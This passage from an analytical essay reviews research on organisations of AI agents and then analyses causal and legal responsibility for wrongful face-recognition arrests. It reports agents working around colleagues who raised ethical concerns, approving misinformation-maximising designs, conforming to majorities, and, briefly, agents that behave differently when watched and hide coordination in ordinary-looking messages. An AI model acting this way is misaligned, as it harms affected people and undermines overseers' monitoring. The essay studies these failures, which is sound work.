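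Narayanan and Kapoor have since published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Großmann describes as arguing that people and institutions will continue to mediate AI's effects. He agrees, but adds that institutions adapt to new capabilities and incentives, which can create new risks. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that superintelligent AI could bring far greater changes than a normal technology, and suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

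O'Keefe and co-authors argued in 2025 for "law-following" AI agents, which would refuse to break the law for their users. This approach puts the safeguard in the model but leaves legislatures and courts to set the standard. It therefore partly answers the objection about legitimacy, but it would not help where the law permits the harm.

### Organisations of agents

Many deployers now use groups of agents instead of a single agent. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough for the higher stakes. It adds that alignment research needs to move beyond isolated conversations and deal with vast numbers of agents.

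Großmann argues that alignment doesn't carry over from the parts to the whole. A single model's alignment can justify deploying it only if that alignment still holds when the model interacts with other aligned models. If the group needs a separate test, then aligning each model didn't guarantee that the group would be aligned. The same problem arises when the group deals with people and institutions, so someone has to establish alignment again at each level.

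This argument is about guarantees. One counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee, but it gives little evidence of how often aligned agents form a harmful group. Großmann cites several experiments on groups, which use quite different definitions of alignment.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a realistic workplace. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents built from the same model. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy advised a client on a problem such as raising a regional bank's profits. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies, so an illegal solution was always tempting. In the other two tasks, a software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which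 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Another model graded the consultancy's proposals against principles from Claude's constitution. With Opus 4.1, a Claude model, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations on a seven-point scale. This was partly because single agents refused the task more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from organisations, also found those proposals less ethical.

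Transcripts suggest two reasons. First, managers split each task into pieces, and an agent with a narrow piece, such as a financial forecast, tended not to think about ethics. Second, agents who raised ethical concerns received no answer, and their colleagues stopped emailing them. This is a small-scale version of the problem of switching models, since the organisation worked around whoever refused.

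Reviewers did little better. In one run, an agent devised a way to recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked a colleague for approval. The colleague had already written a more balanced algorithm but approved the plan without mentioning that the two conflicted.

Shen and colleagues then repeated the tasks with Opus 4.5, a newer model. The table uses their regression results, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the software tasks, the ethics score measures how much misinformation the recommender avoided, or how few sepsis cases the hospital system missed.

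| Task | Organisation's ethics score minus single agent's, Opus 4.1 | The same difference, Opus 4.5 | Rise in the organisation's score with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| News recommender | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.21 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.17 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. In all three, an organisation of Opus 4.5 agents did about as well as a single Opus 4.1 agent, or slightly better. Großmann cites the experiment to show that individual alignment is not enough. It does show that, but it is also fairly good evidence that better models make organisations of agents behave better.

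This improvement came with a drop in the consultancy's lead over a single agent on business value, from 0.55 with Opus 4.1 to 0.06 with Opus 4.5. A company that set up an organisation of agents to get better business results might therefore prefer to keep the older model.

The gap also depends on the developer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in an organisation. GPT-5-Mini had trouble sending emails in the right format, so its organisations often did worse than single agents even on business performance. Across 90 consultancies with different structures and sizes, structure made little difference to the results.

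### Following the majority

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler kind of group, in which each of 50 agents held one of two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. The researchers repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked it to choose one of the two to support. The agents had no memory and gave no reasons. The experiment covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

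Let $m$ be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. In almost every case, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\},$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and $h$ measures its own preference. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

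An agent with $\beta=2$ and $h=0.2$ chooses its preferred opinion 69% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 6% of the time when 95% of the group holds the other opinion. A group of such agents can therefore remain almost entirely on the side that each of them would usually reject in an even split.

This can happen whenever $\beta$ is greater than 1 and the preference is weaker than

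$$h_c=\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}-\tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}.$$

The limit is about 0.27 for $\beta=2$ and about 0.43 for $\beta=3$, so the more the agents conform, the stronger the preference a majority can suppress. The share of opinion pairs below the limit was more than 60% for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a version of Gemini and about 30% for the version of ChatGPT tested.

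The groups did not reach this state on their own. When Gemma agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently settled on self-identification. They reliably settled on biological sex classification only when about 45 of the 50 agents held that position at the start. On energy, Gemma agents came back to renewables from every starting point.

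An attacker could change a group's opinion by adding stubborn agents to it. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50, the group changed its opinion on gender and kept the new one after the stubborn agents were removed. In some cases, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group would be enough.

"Aligned" here means only that an agent follows its own default opinion, and some of the pairs of opinions were harmless, such as cats versus dogs. The agents also had no information except other agents' opinions. An agent that could check bank records might conform much less. But the agent in the hacking incident gave its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, so conformity can matter in real tasks.

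### The order in which agents speak

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, tested whether the order of the agents changes a group's decisions. They invented 5,760 loan applications, covering every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. Four agents, acting as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, assessed each application in turn. Each saw what the earlier agents had written, and the last one decided.

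| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

Within each row, only the order of the agents changed. With the larger Llama model, at least 1,200 applicants would have received a different answer under the strictest order than under the most lenient one. Changing the order also changes which agent makes the final decision, which may explain part of the spread. This probably explains little of the spread for the large models, whose agents agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time. Those agents also almost never corrected an earlier mistake, so using four of them was hardly more of a check than using one.

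Bajaj and colleagues also had the four agents assess applications separately and a fifth agent make the decision. This removes the effect of order, but with the small Llama model, the group approved 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores. Approval rates for different groups of applicants were nearly equal only because almost everyone got a loan. The larger model still approved fewer applicants with low credit scores (75%) than with high ones (90%).

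Bajaj and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how agents interact and not on the model's scale or alignment. Their results don't support ruling out scale or alignment. Moving from the small Llama model to the large one cut the spread between orders from 59 points to 22 and prevented the group from approving nearly everyone. They didn't vary alignment, so the experiment can't show that it makes no difference. The models are now old, and newer ones might be more or less sensitive to order.

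Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies shows the single agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The studies therefore can't show that perfectly aligned agents form misaligned groups. They do show that ordinary safety training, tested on one agent at a time, doesn't reliably predict what a group will do, which is more useful for a deployer to know.

### Rules for groups of agents

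If organisations of agents fail in some of the same ways as organisations of people, similar rules may help both. An organisation could let any agent's refusal stop a project until a person has looked at it. Other agents could then no longer work around an objection, but there would be more false alarms. If each of ten agents wrongly objected to 2% of legitimate projects, independently of the others, about 18% of those projects would stop.

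*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more complete set of rules. A "governance graph" would define who can act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. Monitors would watch the agents as they work, and rewards and penalties would make following the rules each agent's best option. A companion paper applies the idea to pricing agents that might otherwise learn to collude against consumers.

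Such rules should be easier to enforce on agents than on detectives, because a computer can log every message and action. The operator could then count every skipped check. But the agents may adapt. Großmann cites research in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew someone was watching, and other work in which agents hid their coordination inside ordinary-looking messages.

Someone also has to enforce the rules, which takes effort. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) studies this problem with simulated agents that choose which seeds to plant, whether to trade with each other and how much of the output to share with humans. Between rounds, they can rewrite their own principles. Agents that only share can lose out to selfish ones. Agents that also punish selfishness do better, until others save effort by sharing without punishing anyone. Adding a duty to punish those who don't punish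 creates the same problem one level up, because agents can skip that duty too. A rule that applies to its own enforcement at every level is stable in theory, and the simulations partly confirm this.

Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, applies similar thinking inside a single AI system. The system's modules would compete for computing resources under rules that put misaligned behaviour at a disadvantage. Chai accepts that no such design can guarantee good behaviour, and still wants people to set the rules and monitor the result.

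### Would aligned AI help people repair their institutions?

All these proposals assume that people will keep running the institutions that set the rules. But in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over that work, institutions could drift away from human interests even if no AI system disobeys anyone. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a related failure in 2021, in which competing companies automate one step after another until they produce mostly for each other, and no single system is to blame.

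One reply is that aligned AI would help people prevent this, because an aligned assistant would tell its owner where things were heading and help negotiate a law or treaty. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued roughly this in a public discussion with Critch.

The police cases partly support both views. An AI assistant that read the whole file on Gatlin could have pointed out the recording of his line-up long before the prosecutor learned of it. Aligned AI could make it much cheaper to find such mistakes and sue over them, although police departments would have assistants too.

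But the British police chiefs knew the software was biased when they gave up their higher threshold, so an assistant could have told them little that they had not learned from the tests. Detroit changed its rules after three people sued the city, and a court can enforce the agreement. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, good advice will matter less than whether people keep the power to force such changes. Some of that power depends on being needed, because a strike gives workers no leverage over an employer that can do without them.

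## Dividing causal responsibility among the components

People who want to force a police department to change usually have to show that it helped cause some harm. Whether it helped cause the harm is a narrower question than whether it is to blame. A doctor whose prescription kills a patient has caused the death, but few people would blame her if nobody could have known the drug was dangerous. Causal responsibility concerns a harm that has already happened, unlike component importance, which concerns future risk.

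### Kimberlee Williams

In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. Sean Adams, an investigator at SunTrust bank, sent a security camera image to Crimedex, a national email list for police and private investigators. According to Yu and Wessler, someone on the list ran the image through face recognition software and sent back the name and photograph of Kimberlee Williams. She lived in Lawton, Oklahoma, and had never been to Maryland.

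Nobody has publicly disclosed who ran the search, which software and database they used, or how many other faces the search returned. Most of the details come from three letters the ACLU sent to the county police departments on Williams's behalf, so they give her side.

In its first letter, to Montgomery County, the ACLU (2026) quotes a memo in which Adams told detectives that face recognition had suggested Williams. Adams told the other two counties only that someone had "recognized" her. In April 2020, Montgomery detective Brandon Mengedoht wrote in an email, copied to officers from the other counties, that he was unsure how the bank had identified her and would need "a separate verification". As far as the letters show, nobody did the verification.

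| County | How the warrant application described the lead | What the detective checked |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery | The bank's investigator "developed" her as the suspect | Her photographs against the bank's, and a 2017 arrest over bad cheques |
| Prince George's | The bank had recognised her from earlier thefts | Her photographs against the bank's |
| Anne Arundel | The impostor "was recognized" as her | Her photographs against the bank's, and earlier arrests over bad cheques |

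None of the applications mentioned face recognition. The detectives in Prince George's and Anne Arundel may not have known about it, but they also didn't ask how the bank had recognised a woman from Oklahoma. Police records showed no contact between Williams and Maryland. One of the fraudulent cheques was made out to a name unconnected with the accounts, and the ACLU found no sign that anyone had looked into it.

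On 23 June 2021 Williams went with her daughter, a delivery driver, to drop off food at a military base in Lawton. Guards checked her identity, found that she was wanted in Maryland, and detained her. She spent 23 days in jail in Oklahoma and three months in Montgomery County. Prosecutors there dropped their case on 14 October, and she spent two more months in jail in Prince George's County. Anne Arundel's prosecutors dropped their case on 13 December and Prince George's dropped theirs on 17 December. The jail released her onto the street with no phone and no money.

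Montgomery County's police declined to comment to The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, because of an active investigation. Anne Arundel's police said they corroborate outside tips before applying for charges.

### The but-for test

Courts most often test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for a particular act. To apply that test here, we need a simple model of how Williams ended up in jail.

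```
              ┌─> Montgomery's warrant ────┐
false match ──┼─> Prince George's warrant ─┼─> jail
              └─> Anne Arundel's warrant ──┘
```

Each warrant also required that county's detectives to apply for it without a real check. Let $F=1$ if the search returned Williams, and let $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_3$ equal 1 if the detectives in the first, second and third counties skipped the check. Then

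$$J=\min\{F,\ \max(D_1,D_2,D_3)\},$$

where $J=1$ means that she goes to jail. The minimum means that jail requires both a false match and a skipped check, and the maximum means that one county's skipped check is enough.

Without the false match, no county would have had her name, so the match was a but-for cause. But if Montgomery's detectives had checked, she would still have faced the other two warrants, and the same is true of each of the other counties. Under the but-for test, then, the search is a cause and none of the three sets of detectives is, although they all made the same mistake.

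If only one county had been pursuing her, the match and the skipped check would both have been but-for causes, and that test would have given no reason to rank one above the other.

This assumes that any one of the warrants alone would have put her in jail. Anne Arundel and Prince George's might not have sent an officer to Oklahoma over a single withdrawal. If neither would have, Montgomery's skipped check was a but-for cause of her arrest after all.

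### Actual causes

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a definition of actual cause that he developed with fellow computer scientist Judea Pearl for cases like this. Under this definition, an event is an actual cause of a harm if it meets four conditions.

1. The event and the harm both happened.
2. There is some variation of the case, with other facts changed if necessary, in which removing the event removes the harm.
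3. In that variation, the harm still happens if the event does. This must remain true if we undo some of the changes, or put any of the steps between the event and the harm back to how they really went.
4. The event has no superfluous parts. "The arsonist dropped a match and sneezed" fails this condition.

Montgomery's skipped check meets all four conditions. In a variation where the other two counties did check, Williams goes to jail if Montgomery skips its check and stays free if it doesn't. The other counties' skipped checks and the false match are actual causes too.

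The third condition covers cases where one cause acts before another can. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle's breaking would have depended on Billy's throw, so his throw meets the second condition. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we keep that fact fixed, the bottle doesn't break in the variation where only Billy throws, so his throw isn't a cause.

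Williams's arrest may have been similar. The Banner reports that guards detained her on Montgomery's warrant, while Yu and Wessler refer to "warrants". If Montgomery's warrant alone led to the arrest, the other two counties, like Billy, did not cause it. They still caused some of her later time in jail.

### Degrees of responsibility

Under this definition an event either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility,

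$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other facts we would have to change before the harm depended on this event alone. An event that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each of the six people who voted for the winner could have changed the result alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

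The false match in Williams's case has a degree of responsibility of 1, because without it she would have stayed free whatever the detectives did. Each county's skipped check has a degree of 1/3, because the other two counties would have to behave differently before that check could change the outcome.

If Montgomery's warrant alone led to the arrest, the other two counties have a degree of responsibility of 0 for it. Montgomery's degree depends on which variations we allow. If the other warrants could exist without anyone acting on them, Montgomery's degree is 1, because nothing else has to change. If that seems too far-fetched, its degree is still 1/3.

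Halpern calls $1/(k+1)$ "admittedly a naive definition". He suggests that $1/2^k$ might sometimes fit our intuitions better, which would reduce each county's degree of responsibility to 1/4. He also cites experiments in which people assigned responsibility roughly this way, though later work found that people also considered how many situations would make an event decisive.

### Degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which depends on what someone knew before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely each one seemed:

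$$\text{blame}=\sum_s P(s)\times\text{responsibility in situation }s.$$

Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The man with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each thought there was a one in ten chance his rifle was the loaded one.

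Suppose a detective believes that his county's warrant is the only one. If he thinks there is a 5% chance that the suspect is innocent, his degree of blame for jailing an innocent person is 0.05. But if he should have realised that 40% of such leads point to the wrong person (an invented figure), his degree of blame by that standard is 0.40. Chockler and Halpern allow either standard, and note that different legal theories use what people knew, what they should have known, or what they learned afterwards.

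Oddly, the definition lowers the detective's degree of blame from 0.40 to 0.13 if he learns that two other counties are also about to seek warrants without checking, because his own warrant then matters less. Most people would probably think he should be more worried.

In its letter to Anne Arundel County, the ACLU (2026) criticises Detective Kristine Mays for making no further inquiry despite Mengedoht's emailed warning. But he sent the email on 20 April 2020, 12 days after the date on her statement of charges. The warning therefore can't add to her blame for applying for the warrant, though it could add to her blame for leaving it in place for the next 14 months.

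The matcher has no beliefs, so it can't have a degree of blame. The person who ran the search could have one, but nobody knows who that was or what they knew. Chockler and Halpern warn that their definitions don't settle moral responsibility, because the definitions leave out people's intentions and the alternatives people had.

### Shapley shares

A different method comes from the theory of cooperative games. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members, and it can divide a harm in the same way. Start with a version of the case in which nothing goes wrong. Introduce the failures one at a time and note which one produces the harm. Then repeat this for every possible order. A failure's share is the proportion of orders in which it is the decisive one. In general, with $n$ failures,

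$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(\text{failures up to and including } i)-v(\text{failures before } i)\big],$$

where $v$ is 1 if those failures are enough to cause the harm and 0 if they aren't.

Williams's case has four failures, which can occur in 24 orders. The false match comes first in six of them. In the other 18 it is decisive, because at least one county has already skipped its check, so the match's share is 18/24, or 75%. A county's skipped check is decisive only when it comes second, right after the match. This happens in two orders, so each county's share is 2/24, or about 8%.

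The numbers change while she is in jail, as prosecutors drop their cases. The table is based on the assumption that any one pending case would have kept her there.

| Period in 2021 | Days | Cases pending | Degree: match | Degree: each county with a case | Share: match | Share: each county with a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June to 14 October | 113 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 75% | 8% |
| 14 October to 13 December | 60 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 67% | 17% |
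| 13 to 17 December | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Under both methods, the false match contributed at least as much as any one county throughout, and more than any of them until the last four days. This is because the match had no substitute, while one county's mistake could replace another's.

In the first period, the match's degree of responsibility is three times a county's, but its Shapley share is nine times a county's. Shapley shares add up to 100%, so we can use them to divide the 177 days. The match gets about 127 days, Prince George's 21, Anne Arundel 19 and Montgomery 9. Degrees of responsibility have no fixed total, since several parts can each have a degree of 1.

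Montgomery gets the fewest days, which seems wrong because its officers fetched her from Oklahoma and its detectives were the only ones the bank had told about the face search. Neither fact affects the calculation. The first would matter only in a model that recorded which warrant led to her arrest, and the second is relevant to blame.

Averaging over every order is also questionable. Detectives can't mishandle a match that doesn't exist yet, so only the six orders that begin with the match could have happened. The match is never decisive in those six, so averaging over them alone would reduce its share from 75% to zero and raise each county's to a third. The usual average treats all the failures alike and ignores their timing, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much each one was needed. Anyone who thinks the last person able to prevent a harm is more responsible for it will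 want a different average.

### Which components are in the model

The "false match" in this model combines three steps: software produced a list of candidates, someone chose Williams from it (or took the only name), and Adams treated the result as an identification. If each of these failures was necessary, we can draw them as three components instead of one. We could also merge the three counties into a single component, "the police".

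| Model | Software: degree and share | Each county: degree and share | All police: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false match, three counties | 1 and 75% | 1/3 and 8% | 25% |
| Software, searcher and bank separate, three counties | 1 and 32% | 1/3 and 2% | 5% |
| One false match, police as one component | 1 and 50% | 1 and 50% | 50% |

In the first and last rows, "software" stands for the whole false match.

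The case is the same in all these rows. The degree of responsibility handles extra links in the chain better, since splitting the search into three leaves every degree unchanged. Both methods give different results depending on whether we count the police once or three times. With Shapley shares, adding two careless counties reduces the combined share of the police from 50% to 25%. This is hard to defend, because a department shouldn't be able to reduce the responsibility of the police by pointing out that its neighbours were careless too.

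Halpern regards this dependence on the model as an advantage because it moves the argument to which model best describes the world. He is right that the argument belongs there, but this dependence also means that we can learn little from a figure such as 75% unless we know what else was in the model.

People can also leave something out of a model without realising it. As Halpern points out, if a model of someone's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, smoking can't be a cause in it. Similarly, anyone who relied on the Maryland warrant applications would have built a model with a bank investigator and a detective but no face search, and would have put Williams's arrest down to human error.

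### What counts as normal

The definition of actual cause can give strange results when it allows any variation. Halpern describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a man's coffee when nobody has poisoned it. The man survives, and the antidote counts as a cause because it would have saved him if the coffee had been poisoned. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore allow only variations that are at least as normal as what happened.

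"Normal" can mean what usually happens, what morality requires or what a rule or convention demands, and the choice can change whether the detectives count as causes. If checking a lead is normal, failing to check it remains a cause. But if "normal" means what detectives usually do, and most of them skip the check, then a scenario in which they check is less normal than the real case and may not count. Careless detectives would then no longer be causes, because carelessness had become common. Defining "normal" by the detectives' duties avoids this problem.

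Their written duties are less clear. None of the three departments had a face recognition policy at the time. The ACLU alleges that Mays broke Anne Arundel's general rules, including one that requires officers to explain how they identified a suspect. But the versions it cites are dated 2023 and 2026, so they don't establish what the rules were in 2020.

The same problem applies to the software. It is normal for a matcher without a threshold to return an innocent person when the culprit isn't in the database. The match may not count as a cause of Williams's arrest by that standard, but it does if the standard is a perfect matcher.

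The matcher correctly identified Jason Vernau in a bank video, but the video was the wrong one. The match was still a cause of his arrest. If only departures from normal behaviour count as causes, the match could be excluded, since a matcher is meant to name the man in the picture. That standard is suitable for finding out which component malfunctioned, but not for deciding whether police should have run the search at all.

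### Whether a missing check can be a cause

Each detective contributed mostly by not doing something. Halpern thinks that omissions can be causes, and gives the example of a doctor who forgets to treat a patient. But in a hospital with 100 doctors, any of the other 99 could also have treated the patient. In a model that includes all of them, every doctor is a cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, because treatment by any one would have been enough.

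Williams's case could produce the same result. Suppose an officer at the Oklahoma jail could have cleared her on the first day by looking at her social media posts. That officer's failure to look would have a degree of responsibility of 1 for the rest of her time in jail, compared with 1/3 for each county that sought a warrant without a proper check.

Halpern again appeals to what is normal. Doctors normally treat only the patients assigned to them, so only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause. In the same way, the Maryland detectives had the job of investigating the fraud and the Oklahoma jail staff didn't. This seems right, but it means that someone has to decide whose job the check was before doing the calculation.

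The responsibility of the magistrates who approved the warrants is harder to judge. They were supposed to review the evidence, but the applications left out that it had started with a face search. In its letter to Prince George's County, the ACLU (2026) argues that a magistrate who had known this would or should have refused the warrant. If that is true, the omission was a separate cause, and the bank's vague memo contributed to the omission.

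### People working with AI

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, discuss earlier attempts to apply these methods to groups. In 2019 Friedenberg and Halpern proposed assigning blame to a group as a whole and then dividing it with Shapley shares. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) used actual causation to divide responsibility among agents who, much like the three counties, act over time when none of them can see the whole situation.

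Qi, Schölkopf and Jin object that Shapley shares can put more blame on whoever contributes more to a task, so a model that does most of a task may get most of the blame. They also object that the calculations in these approaches rely on real-world probabilities and not on what a responsible AI system ought to know. This second objection seems too strong for Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which can use what someone should have known.

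Their own measure compares two policies, such as letting an AI handle the easy cases ($a$) and leaving everything to people ($a'$):

$$\delta(a,a')=\max\{0,\ P(\text{error}\mid a)-P(\text{error}\mid a')\}.$$

They then reduce the result if the first policy saves money or time. For a particular error, they ask whether a person working alone would also have made it and whether the AI had asked for help.

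The test used 5,863 chest X-rays. One neural network diagnosed pneumonia and referred the cases it was unsure about to a stronger network, which stood in for a doctor.

| Would the "doctor" alone have made the error? | Did the AI ask for help? | Who is responsible | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The doctor | 2 |
| Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed its rule for asking | 83 |
| No | No | The AI and whoever designed its rule for asking | 73 |

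The AI and its designers are responsible for 156 of the 158 errors. But in 83 of those cases, asking for help would have changed nothing, so the failure to ask wasn't a cause by the but-for test. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin accept this, because they think an AI should always consider whether a person might prevent a mistake. This standard is sensible for designing the AI, but it measures whether the AI followed a good rule, not how much harm it caused.

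The scheme also fits the police cases badly. Detectives working without a matcher would never have heard of Williams, so her arrest is an error that people alone would not have made. Read literally, the rule would hold the AI and its designers responsible but not the detectives, who reviewed the match and decided to seek a warrant. The rule assumes that the AI either decides alone or hands the case to someone who will get it right if they would have done so unaided, so it doesn't account for a reviewer misled by the AI's answer.

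## Who is morally and legally answerable

Knowing what caused a wrongful arrest doesn't settle who should answer for it. Someone who is answerable owes people an explanation, and perhaps compensation, or deserves punishment. The search for an answerable person can fail because too many people took part, because nobody could have controlled the machine, or because blame falls on someone who had little control.

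In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the first difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson still held an official responsible if his act or omission helped cause the outcome and he did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected both blaming only the person at the top and blaming the group as a whole.

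The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. It is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and control it. Matthias argued that machines that learn can behave in ways neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted. In those cases nobody meets the condition, and finding out more about who did what would not change that.

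The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the backup driver but not Uber.

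### Which problem fits the arrests

There is hardly any responsibility gap in the known arrests. Detectives could not have predicted which face the software would rank first, but they only needed to know that it might be the wrong one, and written policy in St. Louis and Jacksonville Beach stated this. They could also have checked the match. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) summarises The Washington Post's findings on eight wrongful arrests. Police failed to check alibis in six cases, failed to collect key evidence in five, and ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three.

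Many hands better describes Kimberlee Williams's case, which involved an unknown searcher, a bank investigator, detectives in three counties and the magistrates who approved the warrants. Part of the difficulty is missing records, which a log of the search would fix. But even with a complete log, each county could truthfully say that the other two would have had her jailed anyway. By Thompson's standard this is a poor excuse, since every skipped check was a cause and nobody forced the detectives to skip it. Two of the counties have a somewhat better excuse because they may not have known about the face search.

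The detectives don't fit Elish's definition of a crumple zone, because they had a good deal of control. Blaming them alone can still shield the department and the vendor from blame. A department that says one officer broke the rule avoids explaining why no supervisor noticed, and the vendor can point to the same rule. If anyone in these cases fits the definition, it is probably the witness. The restaurant manager who picked Robert Dillon had no control over how the police had found him, but they used her choice to defend the arrest.

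### Three answers to the question of blame

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should usually fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. American courts use a related test for negligence, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Someone is careless if

$$B<P\times L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of a precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it, and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose that a few calls and a request for bank records cost a detective $200 worth of time and would reliably clear an innocent suspect. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 to settle his lawsuit, which can serve as a rough value for the loss. The check is then worth making unless the chance that the suspect is innocent is below 1 in 1,500. Few detectives could believe that about a face match on a blurred still.

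The problem with this answer is that someone other than the person checking often determines how burdensome the check is. An hour's check is a greater burden on an overloaded detective than on one with time to spare, and the department sets the caseload. A vendor or police administrator could also set one match threshold for all searches, which might be less burdensome than thousands of separate checks, although it would lose some correct matches.

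So perhaps we should blame whoever designed the detective's role, including his caseload, his training and what his supervisor asks to see. This is close to Elish's argument, and it holds answerable people who could explain the arrest and prevent another like it. But often nobody designed the role. Rasmussen's account of drift suggests that a habit of skipping checks can grow out of many small adjustments that nobody planned. The role also doesn't excuse everything done in it, since no caseload required a detective to steer Michael Feldman back to Christopher Gatlin's photograph.

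Lazzaro prefers to hold institutions answerable, and thinks the software's errors matter less than the failures of the police who rely on it and the lawmakers who let them. Philosophers such as Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be responsible in its own right. If it has procedures for gathering evidence, making decisions and correcting them, it can fail in ways that no single member did, as when a police department never counts its uncorroborated arrests.

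The best objection is that a city pays compensation out of taxes, some of which come from the people its police wrongly arrested, while the officers and managers involved may lose nothing. Court-ordered changes avoid part of this problem. According to the ACLU of Florida, Dillon is asking for new policies as well as money.

These answers don't conflict, because blame, unlike Shapley shares, doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. A detective can be wholly to blame for seeking a warrant without a check, and his chief wholly to blame for running a department where that was normal. Compensation does have a fixed total, because Dillon should be paid only once, so the law needs rules about who pays.

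### Suing the detective

In the United States, people wrongly arrested by the police usually sue under Section 1983, a federal statute that allows claims against people who violate constitutional rights while using government authority. The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for an arrest, a much lower standard than proof of guilt.

Alain Vizcay Osorio sued Ryan Kilmer, the detective who identified him in Florence, Kentucky, in a case that tests whether a face match alone can justify an arrest. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss *Osorio v. Kilmer* and denied Kilmer qualified immunity for now. ID Tech reports Meredith's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, so Kilmer may still show that he had other evidence, or win immunity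 later.

Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" when they acted. Its defenders say that officers shouldn't have to pay for failing to predict how courts will rule. In *qualified immunity*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, Cushing (2026) objects that courts demand an earlier case with almost identical facts. He quotes federal appeals judge Don Willett's complaint that officials can escape the consequences as long as they were "the first to behave badly".

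This would be a serious obstacle for people arrested after a face search, because the technology is new and few courts have ruled on it. Kilmer argued that the alleged misconduct violated no clearly established law. Meredith's decision seems to rest on the older, more general rule that an arrest needs probable cause, which applies whether the unsupported claim comes from software or an anonymous caller. But one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a detective in another state could still argue that the law there was unclear.

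A signed warrant normally helps the officer too, because a judge has already found probable cause. It helps much less if the officer left out facts that would have changed the judge's mind. Meredith saw "good reason" to think nobody would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Dillon and Lipps allege similar omissions by the police.

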